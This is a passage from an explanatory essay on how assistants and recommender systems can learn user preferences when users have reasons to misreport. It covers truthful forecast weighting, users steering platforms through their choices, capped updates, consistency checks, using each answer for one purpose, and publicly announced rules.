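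Beliefs do have the advantage that someone can often check them against what happened. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, use this to decide how much influence each person gets. In their main example, a navigation service asks drivers how likely it is that a road is congested. It averages their reports, giving some drivers more weight than others, and trains a language model on the result. When traffic sensors later show what happened, the service updates each driver's weight:

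new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error).

The number α sets how fast the weights fall. The weights follow the quadratic scoring rule, with influence as the reward instead of money, so a driver maximises their expected weight by reporting honestly.

The incentive to report honestly is weak in any one round but adds up. With five drivers and 500 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.05. A driver who believes 80% but reports 100% loses about 0.2% of their expected weight each time. If they do this in every round, they can expect to have about a third of the weight they would have had if they had reported honestly.

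Hedge, a popular rule for weighting people's reports, shrinks each person's weight exponentially with their error. Hao and Duan proved that it rewards some people for exaggerating. Another common method estimates reliability from agreement with the majority, so people can gain influence by copying the majority. Small changes to a weighting rule can remove the incentive to misreport.

Hao and Duan also guarantee that the group forecast will eventually be nearly as accurate as the best driver's forecasts. The guarantee takes effect slowly. After 500 rounds with five drivers, it still allows the group's average squared error to be up to 0.12 higher than the best driver's. For comparison, always forecasting 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25. In a simulation, the method did much better than the guarantee requires, and the best of five workers had more than 90% of the total weight by the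 end. But this worker was easy to identify, because their forecasts were off by at most 10 percentage points and the next best worker's were off by at least 45.

The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to judge whether radio channels were busy. The reports came from radio receivers, so the experiment did not test whether people are honest.

The method can tolerate some errors in the outcome data. If the sensors are wrong 5% of the time, a driver whose true estimate is 80% does best by reporting 77%, and no driver's best report is more than 5 points away from their belief. A larger problem is that the theory assumes drivers want weight for its own sake. A driver who wants to keep traffic off their own street may misreport to cause a false congestion warning, even if this lowers their weight later.

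An assistant trying to learn a user's values needs to know what the user believed, even if it was wrong, whereas Hao and Duan's service is designed to produce the most accurate forecast. Suppose a user declines a good gamble after badly underestimating its chances. If the assistant discounted the user's reported estimate, it might attribute the refusal to a dread of losses rather than the low estimate.

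### Misleading an algorithm through actions

People can lie to an algorithm in words with little consequence to themselves, but if they mislead it through their actions, they also experience the results of those actions. Fickinger and colleagues explored this in their work on multi-principal assistance games, where several people make choices for themselves and a robot then acts to maximise their total payoff. Suppose a user gives up $2 today by refusing a gamble they like, to make a shared robot more cautious. If the extra caution will be worth only $1 to them, the deception leaves them $1 worse off.

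The balance can change when people use the same algorithm repeatedly. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who steer a platform designed to keep them engaged for as long as possible. They can decide whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long they continue.

Suppose a user wants calm music for work, which is worth 10 points to them per session. The platform prefers to play a distracting singer, who is worth 8 points but holds their attention twice as long. To get calm music, the user has to refuse the singer and give up 8 points each time. If other users' behaviour makes the platform favour the singer, refusing is worthwhile only for a user who looks more than

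10/(10 − 8) = 5

interactions ahead. Users who don't look that far ahead listen to the singer, and the platform keeps playing what suits it.

Shirali found that a signal requiring a little effort can help, such as an extra click to show disinterest. If users lose 1 point by clicking, they need to look only 3.5 interactions ahead. The platform can tell from the click what kind of user they are, so they can accept the singer nearly half the time without being misunderstood. The model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the platform has worked out how they behave. Shirali did not test it on people, but it supports giving users a direct way to say what they want, so they don't have to show it by refusing things they would enjoy.

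### Limiting what one answer can change

Assistants can also discourage misreporting without payments or a new training method. For example, they can limit the effect of each answer, but some limits give users a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the caution setting is 0.5, the user wants 0.6, and the assistant moves the setting a fifth of the way towards each report. An honest report moves the setting only to 0.52, while a report of 1.0 moves it to exactly 0.6.

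Now suppose the assistant moves all the way to the user's report, but never by more than 0.05 at a time. An honest report moves the setting from 0.5 to 0.55, and exaggerating can't move it further. After a second honest report, the user has the setting they want. The drawback is slower learning, since a user who wants 0.9 has to answer eight times.

This limit works because the user reports the setting they want. If they instead report a belief, and want the assistant to act on a higher number than the one they believe, the limit slows the effect of their lies but doesn't stop them from lying. Taking the median of one user's answers doesn't help either, because that user controls all of them.

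The evidence for limits is mostly theoretical. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how much damage one unrestricted rater can do. Wojtowicz and colleagues reported losses of 16% to 42%, which roughly indicate the harm from ignoring how strongly people feel. Neither study measured whether limits make people more honest.

### Checking answers against later behaviour

An assistant can also check whether a user's later choices fit their answers. Suppose a user says they were undecided about a gamble with an 80% chance of success, which implies L = 4. If they later accept a similar gamble that they say has a 70% chance, L can be at most about 2.3. This choice conflicts with the earlier answer, but the assistant can't tell whether the user lied, changed their mind or made a careless choice.

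Honest people will often fail this check. Suppose one honest user in six fails it, the share of students in Blanco and colleagues' London experiment whose choices didn't fit their stated beliefs. If 60% of liars fail it and one user in ten lies, about 71% of the users who fail would be honest, so an assistant that penalised failures would mostly punish honest people.

Detecting misreports by comparing forecasts with outcomes takes many observations. A traveller might report an 80% chance of delay for each of 20 flights but believe the chance is 65%. If that belief is accurate, the expected number of delays is 13. An honest traveller whose 80% forecasts are accurate would still see 13 or fewer delays about 9% of the time. As with central bankers' forecasts, even a long record can't separate a liar from someone who is sincerely mistaken.

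The check also requires the assistant to record what users do, which they may not welcome. Users who know about the check may change their behaviour to match their answers. Hao and Duan's method gives theoretical support for rewarding accurate forecasts, but not for judging honesty by whether people's choices fit their answers.

### Using each answer for one purpose

If an assistant stores answers, users have a reason to consider how those answers will affect future decisions as well as the current one. The assistant could avoid this by using some answers only for the current decision and then deleting them.

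But the assistant still needs some answers to learn from, and users can lie in those. If it draws lots after each answer to decide how to use it, users won't know which ones to distort. Suppose a lie would cost a traveller $1 through a worse booking today and gain them $3 through better treatment later. If the assistant uses the answer for both purposes, lying gains them $2. If it uses the answer for today's booking nine times in ten and for learning the rest of the time, lying gains them

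0.1 × $3 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.60

on average. Today's booking now does the job of a payment for accuracy.

Under this arrangement, the assistant learns from only a tenth of the answers and has to make a tenth of its bookings without using them. The arrangement also doesn't address lies too small to change the booking, or users who want a different booking from the one the assistant would choose.

No study has tested such a scheme, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Haupt and colleagues' survey found interest in a private mode among TikTok users, which suggests that people would behave more freely if a platform didn't learn from them. But Treiman and colleagues' participants kept behaving differently after the training ended, so an assistant may have to separate the two uses from the start.

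### Announcing the rules

Some users exaggerate only because they wrongly expect the assistant to discount their answers. If the provider publicly promises to take answers at face value, and these users believe it, they have no reason to exaggerate.

Promising to follow a rule doesn't stop users from lying if the rule rewards it, but a promise can make a better rule credible. Instead of doubling every L it infers, which rewards users for understating L, a provider that wants a safety margin could announce that the assistant will use each person's L but never go below 1.5. A user with L = 2 then gets what they want by being honest. A user with L = 1 gets 1.5 and can't lower it by lying. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' terms, the provider has published a menu that users can't enlarge. The drawback is that users whose L is above 1.5 lose the safety margin.

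The provider also gives up using old answers in new ways. If it breaks its promise once, users have reason to doubt the next one. Keeping the promise matters more than publishing every detail. For example, under Wojtowicz and colleagues' random method, honesty is the best strategy even for people who don't know their chance of being picked, as long as their reports can't change that chance.

Experiments suggest that giving people too much detail can backfire. In Cen and colleagues' study, listeners changed how they rated songs when they learned what information the algorithm used. In Danz and colleagues' study, students gave more false reports when they saw the numbers that determined their payments. In Vossler and colleagues' tree-planting study, people facing real costs gave similar values whether or not the researchers explained how their votes would count. A short promise about what the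 assistant will and won't do with an answer may therefore work better than a full explanation of how it learns, though no experiment has compared the two among assistant users.
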